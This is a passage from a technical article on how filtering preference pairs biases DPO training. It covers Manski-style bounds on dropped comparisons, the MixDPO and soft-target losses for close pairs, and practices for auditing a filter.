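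If the model can express the true relation and the pilot is accurate and comes from separate data, the estimate has exactly twice the variance of one from the full dataset, however few labels remain. Keeping each label with five times the probability, and giving extra weight to any whose probability would exceed one, reduces the variance to 1.2 times that of the full-data estimate. If the model can't express the true relation, the method still approaches the best fit to the full data as long as the pilot does. A single offset for all A-wins doesn't guarantee this, as the oatmeal example showed. Inverse-probability weights also lead to the best fit, but with more variance.

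The rule that drops high-loss pairs instead removes the most surprising labels and makes no correction. Its defenders can reply that surprising preference labels include many mistakes, whereas Fithian and Hastie tested their method on simulations and web spam. If all 100 B-wins in the example were mistakes, they would make up two-thirds of the kept labels. The corrected estimate would still be 90%, the same as with the full data, because the method corrects for the selection but not for labelling errors.

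An offset can't correct for a filter that removes every mismatch, because b is then infinite. It also can't correct for a minimum score gap when the ratings that measure the gap also choose the winner, because the shift then depends on the true gap, which is unknown. The developer would need to model the rating errors, as Heckman's correction and the tie-aware losses do.

### What the kept pairs can bound

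Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer a more detailed answer, A, to a shorter one, B. A filter dropped 40% of the comparisons before anyone labelled them, and 70% of the kept labels favour A. The kept comparisons that favour A therefore make up 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%, of all comparisons. The dropped comparisons could all favour B or all favour A, so A's overall share lies between 42% and 82%.

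The economist Charles Manski (1989), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, derived bounds of this kind from the fact that the missing values must lie in a limited range. The version for probabilities appears in his book *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003):

P(kept) × P(A | kept) ≤ P(A) ≤ P(kept) × P(A | kept) + P(dropped)

The width of the range always equals the share of comparisons dropped. As Manski (2026) explains in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, more data does not narrow the range, because a larger sample also has more missing outcomes. At β = 0.1, the ideal DPO model could make A anywhere from 25 times less likely to 3.8 million times more likely relative to B. The kept pairs also don't settle which answer people prefer. With 40% of comparisons dropped, more than 83% of the kept labels would have to favour A to establish that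 people prefer it.

Such wide ranges have discouraged statisticians. Manski recounts that William Cochran, who had helped propose a similar worst-case analysis of surveys in 1954, later judged its error values too large to be useful. Manski answers that narrowing the range requires assumptions, which readers can then judge for themselves. Assuming that the dropped pairs resemble the kept ones gives an overall share of exactly 70%. A weaker assumption is that people lean the same way on the dropped pairs but no more strongly, so between 50% and 70% favour A there. The overall share is then between 62% and 70%.

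Even the milder assumption can fail. In the earlier example of a scorer with a length bias, people chose the longer response half the time overall, but 88% of the time among the 4.6% of pairs with gaps above two standard deviations. They must therefore have chosen it slightly less than half the time among the dropped pairs. The milder assumption would give a range of 52% to 88%, which excludes the true value of 50%. The bounds without assumptions, 4% to 99%, include it.

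Splitting the candidates randomly in half and applying a different filter to each half can narrow the range more safely. Suppose the second filter drops half of its comparisons and 30% of the kept labels favour A, which gives a range of 15% to 65%. Because the split is random, the underlying share favouring A is the same in both halves apart from chance, so it must lie where the two filters' ranges overlap, between 42% and 65%. Manski uses the same method with patients of different doctors, where the assumption that the groups are alike is harder to defend.

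Labelling a random sample of the dropped pairs is better still. A sample of 400 estimates A's share of the dropped pairs with a standard error of at most 2.5 points. Since dropped pairs are 40% of the total, this adds a standard error of at most 1 point to the overall share. The 400 labels therefore narrow the 40-point range to about 4 points.

### Training on close pairs with another loss

A developer can also keep pairs with close scores and train on them differently. In February 2026, Pang and colleagues split UltraFeedback into three groups by score gap and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. As the gaps shrank, the training loss fell more slowly, the model ranked fewer pairs in the labelled order, and its AlpacaEval win rates dropped.

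MixDPO applies DPO only to pairs with a gap of at least 0.5, in order from widest to narrowest. It then uses supervised fine-tuning on the 7,387 pairs with smaller gaps, which teaches the model to reproduce the chosen response. The table gives AlpacaEval results for the Llama model, with GPT-4.1 as judge.

| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Unadjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 10.2% |
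| DPO on all pairs | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| MixDPO, supervised below 0.5 | 14.4% | 36.7% |
| MixDPO, supervised below 1 | 6.5% | 25.5% |
| MixDPO, supervised below 1.5 | 3.8% | 2.6% |

The comparison with DPO involves several changes at once, because the DPO model came from another group and MixDPO also sorts the pairs. In a cleaner test, three models received the same DPO training on the wider pairs. The first stopped there, the second continued with DPO on the close pairs, and the third switched to supervised training on them. The third had a notably higher length-controlled win rate than the first, so the close pairs contained something useful.

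However, the gain holds only at the lowest threshold. When Pang and colleagues measured gaps with a reward model instead of the original ratings, the length-controlled win rate was 7.1%, below that of ordinary DPO. On Arena-Hard, MixDPO lowered the Llama model's win rate from 20.4% to 16.6%. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model improved from 5.1% to 7.7% on AlpacaEval and barely changed on Arena-Hard.

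Supervised training uses only the chosen answer, so the loss would be the same whatever the rejected answer was. From the two equally scored descriptions of Ninette de Valois, the model would learn to write the one that states a confidence of 95%, but it wouldn't learn whether people care about that statement. MixDPO therefore restores the prompts and good answers that a gap rule removes, but not the evidence about how people choose between similar answers.

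Losses that use graded preference strength keep the comparison. Song describes one such method, MMPO, which turns the score gap into a soft target. If the scores imply a probability q that people prefer the chosen response, the loss can weight the two possible labels by q and 1 − q, as in Direct Nash Optimization. The target for the implicit gap is then the log-odds of q. A pair with q = 0.55 has a target of 0.2, while a hard label would push its gap up without limit. At the first training step, this pair pushes the gap a tenth as strongly as it would with a hard label, and a tie, with q = 0.5, doesn't push it at all. Close pairs can then stay in the data without their winners being treated as certain. Phoenix-VL 1.5 uses a reward model's probabilities in this way.

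Soft targets require a scorer whose score gaps can be converted into probabilities. For raw ratings, the conversion could be q = σ(k × score gap), with k fitted to human labels. If people agree with 62% of the scorer's choices at a gap of one point, k is about 0.5. If k is too large, the targets become overconfident, as hard labels are, and if it is too small, every preference is weakened. Soft targets also keep the scorer's biases. If the scorer favours longer answers, so do the targets, but the data still includes the pairs in which a shorter answer wins. A high threshold would remove most of those pairs.

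### Auditing a filter

The easiest way for a developer to measure the effects of a filter still in use is to log the share of candidate pairs it keeps, broken down by topic, length, score level and annotator agreement. Splitting the log by label as well shows directly how much the filter shifts the balance of labels. Suppose it keeps 48% of pairs in which the longer answer won and 32% of pairs in which the shorter one won. The filter then adds log(0.48/0.32), or about 0.41, to the log-odds that the longer answer wins, which turns an even split into 60–40.

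Published studies report some of the information needed to measure what a filter removed. The LLM-jp-4 report lists the pairs that remained from each source, but not the candidates. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* plots the prompts that each model lost to filtering. Tsai and colleagues reported the average rating of rejected responses at each score threshold. Pandya and colleagues compared how common each category of sexism was under majority and minority labels, which is a check on filtering by agreement. Bharadwaj and colleagues counted how often chosen responses had style features such as list formatting, but only in one finished dataset.

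The test set should come from the candidate pairs before filtering. Wang and colleagues simulated missing feedback in three preference datasets but left the test data unmodified. Chen and colleagues tested their translation models on held-out tied pairs and found large, erratic gaps that training on clear pairs had produced. A filtered test set can't reveal such problems. Results should also be reported separately for pairs above and below the filter's threshold, since an average over all pairs can hide a decline among the close ones.

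To separate the effect of selection from that of having less data, a developer needs to train a comparison model on a random subset of the same size, for the same number of steps. Deng et al., Lin et al., Qi et al., and Huang, Wu et al. all included random subsets. Tsai et al. did not include one in their threshold sweep, so their results mix the two effects. Random selection can be hard to beat. Qin et al. compared selection methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and found that a classifier trained on a random 30% of the data reached 90.2% accuracy. With the same amount of data, one selection method reached 91.7%, but another reached only 80.1%.

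The final evaluation needs a different scorer from the one used for filtering. Deng and colleagues filtered with a reward model and used GPT-4 as the judge, whereas Tsai and colleagues used GPT-4o both to rate the training responses and to judge the results. Pang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge, which is only partly independent because the ratings in UltraFeedback came from GPT-4, an earlier model from the same company. In their French–English experiment, Chen and colleagues selected pairs with BLEURT, and a drop in BLEU revealed a problem that the BLEURT scores did not show.
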